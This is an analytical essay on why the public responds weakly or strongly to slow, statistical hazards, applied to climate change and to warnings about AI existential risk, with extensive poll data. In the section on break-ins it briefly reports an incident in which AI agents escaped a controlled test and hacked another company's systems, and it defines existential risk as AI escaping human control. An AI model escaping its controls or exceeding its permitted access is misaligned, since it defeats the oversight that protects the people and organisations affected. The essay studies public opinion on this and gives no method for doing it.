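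Sparkman and colleagues did not test whether misjudging what others think makes people less alarmed or less active. An experiment could tell a random half of participants the true figures for public opinion, without telling them anything new about the climate. If they then talked about climate change or contacted politicians more than the other participants did, that would support misperceived norms as an explanation, because the danger would feel no closer or more vivid than before.

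### When one person's worry changes nothing

Someone can accept all the evidence about climate change and still reasonably decide not to spend much time on it. Economists call a similar idea rational inattention, meaning that people ignore information when using it would take more effort than it is worth. Kahan and colleagues make the related point that an ordinary person's opinions, purchases and votes have almost no effect on the climate, so that person isn't harmed by being wrong about it but can suffer a lot from disagreeing with friends.

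The argument depends on whose interests people count. Suppose a voter has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding an election, and the better climate policy is worth $1,000 to each of 300 million people. The expected value of her vote is:

- to herself: $1,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = $0.0001
- to everyone: $300 billion ÷ 10,000,000 = $30,000

Spending an evening reading about climate policy is a waste of time for someone who cares only about herself, but it could be well worth it if she gives other people's interests even a small fraction of the weight she gives her own. The odds in this example are invented, and she would also have to be right about which policy was better.

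Rational inattention explains why people do little about public problems in general better than it explains why climate change comes last among them. Most American voters have little confidence that people like them can affect federal climate policy, which fits the explanation. But a single voter cannot lower prices or end a war in Iran either, and voters still rank those issues above the climate. Voters do have a private reason to follow prices, because it helps them manage a household budget, but they have hardly any such reason to follow a distant war.

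Hazards that people can reduce on their own help separate this explanation from the psychological ones. A homeowner can test her house for radon and protect her family without waiting for anyone else. If people ignored slow hazards only because their own efforts were useless, they would take radon seriously. Their apparent lack of fear of it suggests that a weak signal of danger matters even when people can protect themselves.

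## What the mechanisms predict for warnings about advanced AI

Psychologists devised most of these explanations to account for public reactions they could already observe, to hazards such as nuclear power and climate change. Advanced AI is a newer test of these explanations. Some researchers and campaigners warn of existential risk from AI, meaning that systems far more capable than today's could escape human control and cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Such an event has no known death rate, so it isn't a statistical hazard in the usual sense. But most people learn about it as they do about statistical hazards, from experts' arguments and estimates.

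### Predictions from each mechanism

The table shows what each mechanism implies about warnings about advanced AI. "Muted" means a weaker response than people would have to a sudden, familiar danger claimed to be equally large.

| Mechanism | Relevant feature of AI | Predicted response | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk as feelings | No sight, sound or smell gives warning of a catastrophe | Muted | Worry |
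| Learning from experience | People use AI every day and usually come to no harm | Muted | Worry |
| Lack of precedent | Nobody remembers an AI catastrophe | Muted | Worry and salience |
| Shifting baselines | New abilities soon seem ordinary | Muted | Salience |
| Finite pool of worry | People already worry about money, war and illness | Muted | Worry |
| Finite pool of attention | The same problems fill the news | Muted | Salience and priority |
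| Rational inattention | One voter can barely affect how companies build AI | Muted | Priority |
| Intentional agents | AI systems can seem to have aims | Strong | Worry |
| Dread | The predicted event is uncontrollable and could kill everyone | Strong | Worry |
| Novelty | The technology is new and its effects are uncertain | Strong | Worry |
| Availability | Films have made a machine takeover easy to picture | Strong | Worry and salience |
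| Cues from leaders | Politicians and AI companies may warn or reassure | Either | All three |

For each mechanism, these predictions specify the direction of the expected effect and a measure for it. They are not predictions in the strict sense, because anyone writing them down in 2026 has probably seen some polls about AI.

Some features of AI could also increase public alarm or reduce it. A chatbot may seem to have intentions, but its users may think those intentions are friendly. Films make a takeover easier to imagine, but they can also make a serious warning sound like a film plot.

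AI differs from climate change in two ways that should increase alarm. It is developing much faster, so people may notice improvements in AI systems over a year or two, while a decade of warming can be hidden by ordinary variation in the weather. AI has also had incidents with named victims, including teenagers who died by suicide after conversations with chatbots. These deaths could draw more attention to AI without making people more afraid of extinction, because they involve a different kind of harm.

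### The case for a muted response

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that campaigners are unlikely to mobilise the public by warning about extinction, and gives three psychological reasons.

One explanation is that people avoid thinking about death. Terror management theory holds that people reminded of their mortality defend their self-esteem and worldview, which can lead them to play down or reject the message. This is hard to reconcile with what people say they worry about. *Priorities for Preventive Action* (Friedman, 2019) used a 2017 survey in which 3,000 Americans compared 100 public risks in pairs. Cancer, terrorism and heart disease ranked highest for worry. People may still avoid dwelling on these dangers, but the thought of death evidently doesn't stop them from worrying.

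Trippenbach and colleagues also cite exponential growth bias, people's tendency to underestimate anything that keeps doubling. Suppose an AI system's ability starts at 1 and doubles every year. Someone who sees it reach 2 after one year and expects the same gain every year will predict 6 after five years, when the correct answer is 32. If AI does improve exponentially, this bias could make people think dangerous AI is further away than it is. But the bias does not always keep people calm, since COVID-19 also spread exponentially at first and caused strong alarm.

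Their third reason is that people have no personal experience to connect with an AI takeover. Psychologists have found that people remember information better when they relate it to themselves (the self-reference effect). Trippenbach and colleagues discuss an apparent exception, *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that they say affected public opinion and policy, but they reply that many viewers remembered the Second World War and that schoolchildren learn about Hiroshima. Yet nuclear war ranked seventh for worry in Friedman's survey, where only 100 of the 3,000 respondents were 75 or older, so few could have remembered that war. If memories of war are not necessary, pictures and stories might be enough to make people fear AI too.

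Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they are inferring how these mechanisms apply to AI and have no direct experimental evidence. Their main new evidence is an October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans that tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk scored lowest overall.

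This is useful evidence about which messages to choose, but it doesn't show that warnings of extinction fail. The method measures only relative appeal, so a message could persuade many people and still come last. Wording also matters a great deal because each theme had three messages. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the average for the mental health theme, which would otherwise have been about zero.

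The test also cannot show why messages about existential risk did badly. People may simply think AI is more likely to take their job than to kill them. A reluctance to think about death does not easily explain the ranking, since messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk. Focus group participants also repeatedly brought up the teenagers' suicides, although thinking about a stranger's death may be less threatening than thinking about one's own.

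Google searches are weaker evidence. Trippenbach and colleagues report that few people searched for "AI extinction", even after the Center for AI Safety published a widely reported warning in May 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine was in the news. But news of a particular death gives people an obvious reason to look up the details, and people who worry about extinction may never search for "AI extinction". Trippenbach and colleagues accept that search patterns are volatile and may not predict lasting mobilisation.

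*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that one audience became more concerned about AI after a talk and discussion at Harvard. The audience's median estimate of the probability of existential risk, if AI development continues unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. People who knew less about the subject beforehand tended to change their estimates more. However, people who attend such a talk are unlikely to be typical, and the survey does not show whether the change lasted or led anyone to act.

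Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, and their co-authors work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a policy organisation. They want stronger AI regulation and believe the existential risks are real, so they have little reason to play those risks down. But they have an interest in showing that the campaign they recommend would work, and their own team ran the message test. An independent test that included a group who saw no message would be more convincing.

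Meier, Fragnière and Dubosson (2026) reach a similar conclusion in a different way in *Risk Denial in the Age of AI*. They suggest that emotional distance and familiarity lead people to accept AI's risks passively, and report that participants often felt powerless and saw AI's rise as inevitable. This evidence is only suggestive, because they interviewed 13 people, had no control group and set out to study denial.

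### The case that people will overestimate the risk

Research on dread and novelty seems to predict the opposite. The AI catastrophe that campaigners describe would be fatal, involuntary, impossible to control and dangerous to future generations. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, a report for the European Food Safety Authority, lists all of these among the qualities that make people dread a hazard.

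Many of the lay people in *Rating the Risks* expected nuclear power to cause far more deaths in a disastrous year than the official safety study estimated. If people respond to AI in the same way, they may treat the worst outcome as if it were likely.

Experts seem to see AI as safer than the public does. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) found that academic AI experts perceived lower risks and greater usefulness. *Determinants of priority for risk reduction* found a similar gap for other hazards, with 150 non-experts judging harm more probable than 122 members of the Society for Risk Analysis did. People who judged harm more probable worried more, and those who worried more wanted more action.

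*Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps arguments about AI risk, includes two speakers who argue that a century of stories about robot takeovers has taught people to expect one. They conclude that public fear is not a rational assessment of the danger.

The case for overestimation has two main weaknesses. First, people can dread an outcome without thinking it likely. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of nuclear war, which people dread but consider relatively improbable. Second, people tend to see less risk in things they find useful, and many find AI useful. In the study of experts and the public, the public gave AI's risks half as much weight as its benefits when judging its value, and experts gave them a third as much. This suggests that dread does not dominate people's judgments of AI in general, though they might judge a takeover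 very differently.

The comparison with experts also does not prove that the public overestimates the danger. Experts on nuclear power could consult accident records and engineering studies of reactors, but nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophe. People who build a technology may also be biased in its favor.

### Where AI falls on the dread and unknown factors

Friedman's survey is an early test, and its results went against the prediction based on dread and novelty. AI ranked 90th of 100 risks for worry, 97th for disaster potential and 88th as a priority for government. Other new technologies also ranked near the bottom for worry, with nanotechnology 97th and high-energy physics experiments 98th. Climate change ranked 46th.

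AI was new and poorly understood, which apparently was not enough to frighten people. But the survey took place more than five years before ChatGPT, and many respondents may never have heard a warning about AI catastrophe. Its measure of disaster potential is also hard to interpret. Heart disease ranked first, which suggests that people were thinking about total deaths instead of deaths in a single event.

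Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, compiled ratings of 1,004 risks, including artificial intelligence, on the nine scales from the original research on dread. The first component, made up largely of dread and fatality, had a correlation of 0.82 with perceived risk. The second explained only slightly more of the variation than the third, fourth or fifth, and did not fully match the original unknown factor. A risk's newness was related to the first component at least as strongly as to the second. This makes it doubtful that, across so many risks, novelty has a separate effect that adds to that of dread.

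Gabbiadini (2024) mapped uses of AI by their perceived social risk and social value and found, unexpectedly, that people rated medical uses as the riskiest. When perceived risk depends on the use, a single rating of "artificial intelligence" is hard to interpret, because one person may have a chatbot in mind, another a machine that reads X-rays, and a third a robot from a film.

Few studies of public attitudes cover the kind of AI that the warnings describe. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of these attitudes and found that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking, was "almost absent" from the empirical research. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025), which covers AI built for specific tasks, found that familiarity, trust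 and privacy influence how risky people think such AI is. It also found little systematic research on how people form these views.

### Fixing the weights in advance

A theory that can explain both calm and alarm predicts neither until someone says how much each mechanism matters. In the simplest case, suppose that dread pushes alarm up by one unit and the lack of visceral cues pushes it down by one:

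Alarm = (weight of dread × 1) − (weight of missing cues × 1)

Dread should raise public alarm about advanced AI while missing cues lower it, so the prediction depends on how each is weighted. The public should be alarmed if dread has twice the weight of missing cues, but calm if the weights are swapped. Someone who chooses the weights after seeing the polls can therefore explain either result.

The solution is to estimate the weights from other hazards before applying them to AI. Hussain and colleagues did something similar for perceived risk, repeatedly fitting their model to some of the 1,004 risks and predicting the ratings of the rest. The nine scales accounted for about 82% of the variation in ratings of the risks left out of the fitting. But perceived risk is closer to belief than to alarm, so these weights can't predict salience or priority.

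Friedman estimated weights for priority. He argues that Americans' priorities depend less on how much harm they think a risk does than on how unfair it is to its victims and how much responsibility government has to protect people from it. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and his simplest full model is:

Priority = 0.287 × harm + 0.479 × unfairness + 0.370 × responsibility − 0.066

The table applies this formula to three of the risks.

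| Risk | Harm | Unfairness | Responsibility | Priority from the formula | Priority in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Climate change | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Nuclear war | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The formula fits AI almost exactly. AI was one of the 100 risks Friedman used to estimate the weights, so this isn't a true forecast, but a single risk should have had little influence on them. Respondents thought nuclear war did about as little harm as AI, but they gave nuclear war far higher priority. If the weights still hold, AI could become a much higher priority without people thinking it does more harm, as long as they come to see its victims as unfairly treated and the government as responsible for protecting them. A child harmed by a company's chatbot fits that description better than the unspecified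 victims in an abstract warning.

Evidence from other hazards also suggests giving little weight to a finite pool of worry and more to limited attention. An experiment reported by the University of Zurich supports this, as apocalyptic warnings about AI did not make people less aware of its present harms. Together, the mechanisms most reasonably predict that many people will say they are worried about AI when asked, but few will name it unprompted or rank it first. Attention should rise after incidents with identifiable victims, then fall. This prediction would be wrong if most people said they were unworried, or if AI became a leading issue for voters without any striking incident.

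### Public feeling and the actual size of the risk

People on both sides of the debate about AI sometimes treat public opinion as evidence about the danger. Public beliefs can be evidence about common risks. Friedman found a correlation of 0.82 between how deadly Americans thought the 100 risks were and how many people each risk killed. He argues that people learn which risks are deadly from doctors and from what happens to those around them.

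People cannot learn about unprecedented catastrophes from records of past deaths. AI tied with nuclear war, asteroid collisions and extraterrestrials for the fewest recorded deaths, although these dangers clearly aren't equally serious.

Public calm is evidence that AI is safe only if people would be less calm if it were dangerous. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, makes this exact:

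Odds of danger after seeing calm = odds before × (chance of calm if dangerous ÷ chance of calm if safe)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is very dangerous. She also thinks there is an 80% chance the public would be calm if it were, and an 85% chance if it weren't. Seeing that the public is calm should lower her estimate only to about 9.5%. Public alarm would also be weak evidence of danger if films and dread would frighten people whether or not AI was dangerous.

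Neither side can establish the size of AI risk by explaining the other side's psychology. People may ignore the risk because they avoid thoughts of death, or fear it because of films, but it could be large or small in either case. *Why They Disagree* records accusations in both directions, including that researchers deny the risks because they are unsettling and that talk of extinction reflects men's anxiety about their status. Even if both were true, the size of the risk would depend on what AI systems can do and how well people can control them.

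Expert assessments address that question more directly. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated the probability and severity of 24 AI risks in a three-round Delphi study, which let them revise their answers after seeing a summary of the group's answers. However, experts can have the same fears and blind spots as everyone else.

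## How the public has responded to warnings about AI

Most Americans tell pollsters that advanced AI worries them, but few treat it as a leading political issue. This is roughly what the psychological research predicts. The reasons for their worry are harder to identify, because warnings from researchers, break-ins by AI agents, fears about jobs and party politics all reached the public at around the same time.

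### Worry when a pollster asks

Worry was widespread by May 2023, about six months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of about 4,400 American adults that month, 61% said AI could threaten humanity's future and 22% disagreed, according to i24NEWS's *Majority of Americans fear AI puts humanity's future at risk*. Many respondents had probably heard warnings already. Reason's *Polls Reveal Americans' Fears About A.I* (2023) describes a March open letter in which researchers and executives called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In an April YouGov poll, almost 70% supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development.

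In Friedman's 2017 survey, AI ranked 90th out of 100 risks by how much people worried about them. Americans may have become far more worried about AI since then, but even in 2017 a person could have believed that AI threatens humanity and still worried more about cancer, terrorism and many other risks.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported at the end of September that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. That is 12 points higher than the 2023 figure, but the questions differ. In 2023, people could agree, disagree or do neither. Quinnipiac offered two degrees of concern, and 38% chose "very concerned" while 35% chose "somewhat concerned", which commits a person to very little.

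Another poll that month, conducted for Politico by the research firm Public First, asked 2,064 Americans how likely they thought a catastrophe was. The news reports *Poll* (The Blaze, 2026) and *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом* (72news.ru) give the results.

| Risk that AI will destroy humanity | Share of Americans |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% |
| Significant | 20% |
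| Moderate | 26% |
| Very small | 15% |
| None | 7% |

It is hard to believe that one American in six really expects AI to destroy humanity. In an earlier survey, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked Americans for the probability that AI would cause human extinction before 2100. The median answer was about 15%, and the most common was about 1%. Opinion may have changed since then, but people probably also have no firm estimate and answer differently depending on the question.

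Many people seem unsure about AI when a poll gives them that option. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on September 20, 2026, 39% said AI was having a negative effect on society and 11% said a positive one, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The other half were unsure or did not answer. Respondents had clearer views about AI companies, and 73% were worried that the companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

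Polls also find broad support for slowing AI down. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) describes a CBS News/YouGov poll that likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development without stopping it.

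Some psychologists would say that these answers express opinions and little fear. Chapman University's annual survey comes closer to measuring fear because it asks people how afraid they are of various things. In April 2026, 51.9% of 1,221 American adults were afraid or very afraid that AI would harm politics, according to Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*. This was the third most common fear, after corrupt officials and American involvement in another world war. But nearly as many, 51.8%, feared that someone they loved would become seriously ill. Few people can dread AI's effect on politics as much as a parent's cancer, so "afraid" in a survey probably covers anything from terror to mild disapproval.

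### What people name without help

The best evidence on salience comes from Britain. Between July 31 and August 2, 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. Participants wrote their own answers. A language model sorted the answers into categories, and the researchers checked the sorting. The table compares the results with those of a 2023 YouGov poll in which Britons chose up to three causes from a list.

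| Cause of extinction | Wrote it unprompted (2024) | Picked it from a list (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear war or weapons | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

Most people wrote three causes in 2024, while the average person in the YouGov poll seems to have picked about two. That should have raised every figure in the first column, and it may explain why the share for climate change was so much higher. The share for nuclear weapons fell anyway, probably because many people wrote "war". AI has no obvious substitute like that, although a few people may have written "technology". Rethink Priorities suggests that people may find extinction from AI plausible once someone mentions it but not think of it themselves. Or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly.

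Nuclear weapons came to mind almost five times as often as AI. This fits the prediction that people respond less to an unprecedented catastrophe, but they may just think nuclear war is more likely.

The 9% is probably out of date, because Britons have heard many more warnings about AI since 2024. It also overstates how often people think about the danger, because the question had already made them think about extinction. Someone might list AI third, after climate change and nuclear war, and never otherwise think about it. The Existential Risk Observatory asked a similar open question in the United States and the Netherlands, and got figures of about 7% and 11%.

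### Where AI ranks among voters' priorities

Before the 2026 midterm elections, American voters gave AI a much lower priority than the cost of living. The table combines Pew's ratings with two sets of AP-NORC results from October, reported in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) and Boston 25 News' *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*.

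| What respondents did | Source | AI | The economy or living costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated 16 issues | Pew Research Center | 44% "very important" | 84% |
| Said which issues were among the most important for their vote | EconoTimes, from AP-NORC | 35% | 85% |
| Said what should be a high priority for the next Congress | Boston 25 News, from AP-NORC | about 40% (new laws on AI) | about 80% |

All three questions let people choose as many issues as they liked, which makes AI look more important than a forced choice would. On election day, November 3, the Associated Press surveyed about 80,000 voters, as described in PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). About four in ten said the economy was the most important problem facing the country and about three in ten said democracy, according to Mediafax's *Americanii s-au întors împotriva lui Trump*. If each voter gave one answer, that leaves about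 three in ten for all other issues combined, including healthcare, immigration, the war in Iran and AI.

AI still ranked two places above environment and climate policy, at 11th of Pew's 16 issues. AI also divided the parties less. Among supporters of Democratic candidates, 54% called AI very important, compared with 34% of supporters of Republican candidates. For environment and climate policy, the figures were 66% and 15%.

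In Friedman's 2017 survey, by contrast, AI had a much lower priority than climate change. If his formula is right, the gap may have closed because more people now hold government responsible for protecting them from AI. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and most people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting such standards. But this explanation is a guess, because nobody seems to have repeated Friedman's survey.

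Many voters react more strongly to data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on. Pew found that 61% of registered voters disliked political leaders who supported building them nearby, while 8% liked such leaders. According to EconoTimes, 72% of adults in Quinnipiac's poll opposed an AI data centre in their own community. In Gallup's October survey, 30% of registered voters called data-centre construction extremely important to their vote, compared with 29% for climate change.

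The Straits Times reports that noise from data centres has angered neighbours and put pressure on politicians, which fits the idea that people respond to hazards they can see and hear. In this case, worry does lead to demands. But a family that complains about a humming building may have no opinion about whether AI will escape human control. People also object to many other large buildings near their homes, so the opposition is weak evidence of how they respond to warnings of extinction.

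### People who misuse AI and agents that act alone

When Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm, and 12% had no opinion. CBS News similarly found that most Americans worried that AI would harm people by acting on its own, and even more worried that people would use it to do harm.

Gilbert's theory could explain this result. A person who uses AI as a weapon clearly means to hurt someone, while a dangerous AI agent might seem more like a faulty machine. But the respondents may simply have judged misuse more likely. People have used many earlier technologies to hurt each other, and an AI agent that harms people on a large scale would be new.

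The survey question measured how many Americans worry more about human misuse of AI and how many worry more about AI agents, but not how much more. Someone who would rate their worry about misuse at 8 out of 10 and their worry about agents at 7 counts the same as someone who would rate them at 8 and 0. The results therefore don't show that Americans are "much more worried" about misuse, as Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, concluded. The 33% who worried more about agents are also a large group for a danger that few Britons mentioned unprompted two years earlier.

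### Did the break-ins frighten people?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. Until then, most warnings about AI escaping control had been about the future. If people were calm because the danger was abstract, this incident should have alarmed them.

The polls show little sign that the disclosures made the public more worried about AI. Quinnipiac asked in March and again in late September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September, 53% expected more harm and 34% more good, little changed from March. Reuters/Ipsos found that the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, but each poll has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the rise could easily be chance. The August poll was also taken after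 the first disclosures, so it cannot serve as a baseline.

Neither question was about AI escaping control. Someone could hear about the break-in, become more afraid of extinction, and still expect a chatbot to help with her homework this year. A better test would have been to ask the same people about extinction in June, August and October.

Other evidence also suggests that the break-ins were not the main cause of worry, because much of the worry came before them. The 61% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll dates from 2023. In May 2025, 77% of Americans wanted companies to take their time and get AI right even if that slowed progress, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025). Chapman University finished its fears survey in April 2026, about three months before the first disclosures. The survey had not asked specifically about AI in earlier years, so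 the high ranking does not show that fear had recently risen.

The incident may have had little effect because it harmed a company's computers, leaving the public with nobody to feel sorry for. It may also have had an indirect effect by prompting some of the warnings that followed in September.

### Did the warnings frighten people?

That month a researcher at Anthropic, another leading AI company, publicly resigned over fears that AI could wipe out humanity. His former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of this happening within the next decade at more than 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for slower development, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI agreed. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents said they had followed the news about companies calling for a slowdown.

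YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports that worry also increased in Britain after that series of warnings. But most of the American polls on worry date from September 13 to 28, when the warnings were still in the news, so they may have caught a brief peak. After extreme heat in Britain, concern about climate change faded within two or three months. The October polls covered votes and priorities, so they cannot show whether worry about AI faded too.

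Trust in the people giving the warnings probably does not explain public worry about AI, since 74% of Americans in Quinnipiac's poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People may still believe an executive who says his own product is dangerous, because he has an obvious reason to call it safe. Alternatively, the warnings may have changed few minds because most people already wanted slower development.

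Experiments can separate these possibilities because researchers decide who reads a warning. *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, from the University of Zurich, describes three experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more afraid of catastrophe, so participants did not simply reject a frightening message, as terror management theory suggests they might.

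Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to test the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does, and they found no sign of this. Participants remained much more concerned about present harms, such as biased decisions and lost jobs, than about a future catastrophe, even after reading about one. This is evidence against the idea that people have a finite pool of worry.

The study is weaker evidence about attention than about worry, because the researchers asked participants about both extinction and other harms from AI, which brought both to mind. A newspaper with space for one story about AI, or a committee with time for one hearing, has to choose. Warnings of extinction could displace other harms from the news or the hearing even if no one becomes less worried about them.

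The audience at the Harvard event on existential risk also became more concerned, but its members were unusually worried to begin with. Their median estimate of the risk before the event was 50%, compared with the 15% that Rethink Priorities found among Americans. Unlike the Rethink Priorities question, the Harvard one assumed that AI development would continue unimpeded, but this probably does not explain the whole gap. Hoes and Gilardi's results are a better guide to the general public because they did not depend on who chose to attend.

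### Jobs

Some of the worry about AI is about jobs rather than extinction. In the AP-NORC survey, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. He also mentioned *The Terminator* and said there was nothing he could do to control what happened.

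People feared that AI would take jobs before the recent warnings. Reason cites a 2022 survey by the software company Tidio that asked people which worries about AI were the least important. In that survey, 52% chose AI taking over the world, and only 5% chose AI taking jobs.

This makes polls about the pace of AI hard to interpret. Theusch might well say AI is developing too fast, and so might someone who fears extinction or someone who is tired of fake pictures. The 64% in the AP-NORC survey therefore does not measure how many people accept the warnings about human survival. Quinnipiac's question about survival is better evidence of that, although "somewhat concerned" is an easy answer to give.

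Using AI may also make people less afraid of it. In the Chapman survey, 46% of people who used AI at least once a week feared that it would harm politics, compared with 55% of those who never used it. Uneventful experience could have reassured the regular users, but people who dislike AI may also avoid using it.

### Party politics

In May 2023, Republicans were somewhat more worried about AI than Democrats. i24NEWS reports that 70% of Donald Trump's 2020 voters and 60% of Joe Biden's were worried about the threat to humanity. By September 2026 the order had reversed. AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious in a poll for The Economist.

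These polls used different questions, but YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers about the same danger over time. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

Cues from politicians fit the difference in concern between liberals and conservatives better than fear of the technology itself does. Both groups could read about the same break-in and use the same chatbots, so such fear should have raised concern in both. Senator Bernie Sanders, a progressive independent, proposed a ban on developing artificial superintelligence, while President Trump opposed slowing down because he wanted the United States to stay ahead of China. The cues were not entirely partisan, though, since Steve Bannon, a close ally of Trump, also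 called for federal action.

People may also worry more about a new technology when the other party is in power. A Democrat was president in 2023 and a Republican in 2026, which could explain why the order reversed. But if so, conservatives should have become less worried once Trump returned to office, and they did not. A third possibility is that liberals are more likely to have office jobs that AI threatens, but these polls do not show whether worry about jobs made people worry more about extinction.

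The gap between the parties also depends on the question. In Politico's poll, 17% on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Including those who saw a significant or moderate risk, the totals were 72% on the left and 61% on the right, a much smaller gap than in The Economist's poll. Neither party has much of an advantage on the issue. In the AP-NORC survey, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither.

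### Other countries

Politico's poll of 12,407 people in six countries found fairly similar views on AI in most of them, which suggests that American politicians are not the main cause of worry about it. The figures were 51% in Britain, 50% in Canada, 48% in both France and the United States, and 45% in Germany. 72news.ru presents these as the shares of people who see a risk in uncontrolled AI development, but they are more likely the shares who wanted a pause, because The Blaze gives 48% as the American answer to that question. Spain was the least cautious, with 40% in favour of continuing development, compared with 31% in the United States.

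Russians also worry about losing control of AI. In an online survey of 1,800 adults between November 3 and 6, 2026, 18% said such fears were definitely justified, 41% said they were probably justified, and 31% thought they were exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026), which reports the results, gives the total who thought the fears justified as over 60%, although the two shares add up to 59%.

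Age seems to have no consistent effect on concern about AI. In Russia, 68% of people over 60 thought the fears were justified, compared with 49% of those under 30. In the AP-NORC survey, young Americans were more concerned than older ones about how fast AI is developing. Yet in the 2025 American poll, 91% of baby boomers preferred slower development, compared with 74% of Generation Z. These mixed results are a problem for any theory that people fear AI mainly because they did not grow up with it.

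American party politics may explain which Americans worry most, but it cannot easily explain why about half the people in Britain and Canada apparently want a pause too. One possible reason is shared human psychology. Another is that people in these countries have used similar chatbots, read many of the same warnings and watched the same films about killer robots.
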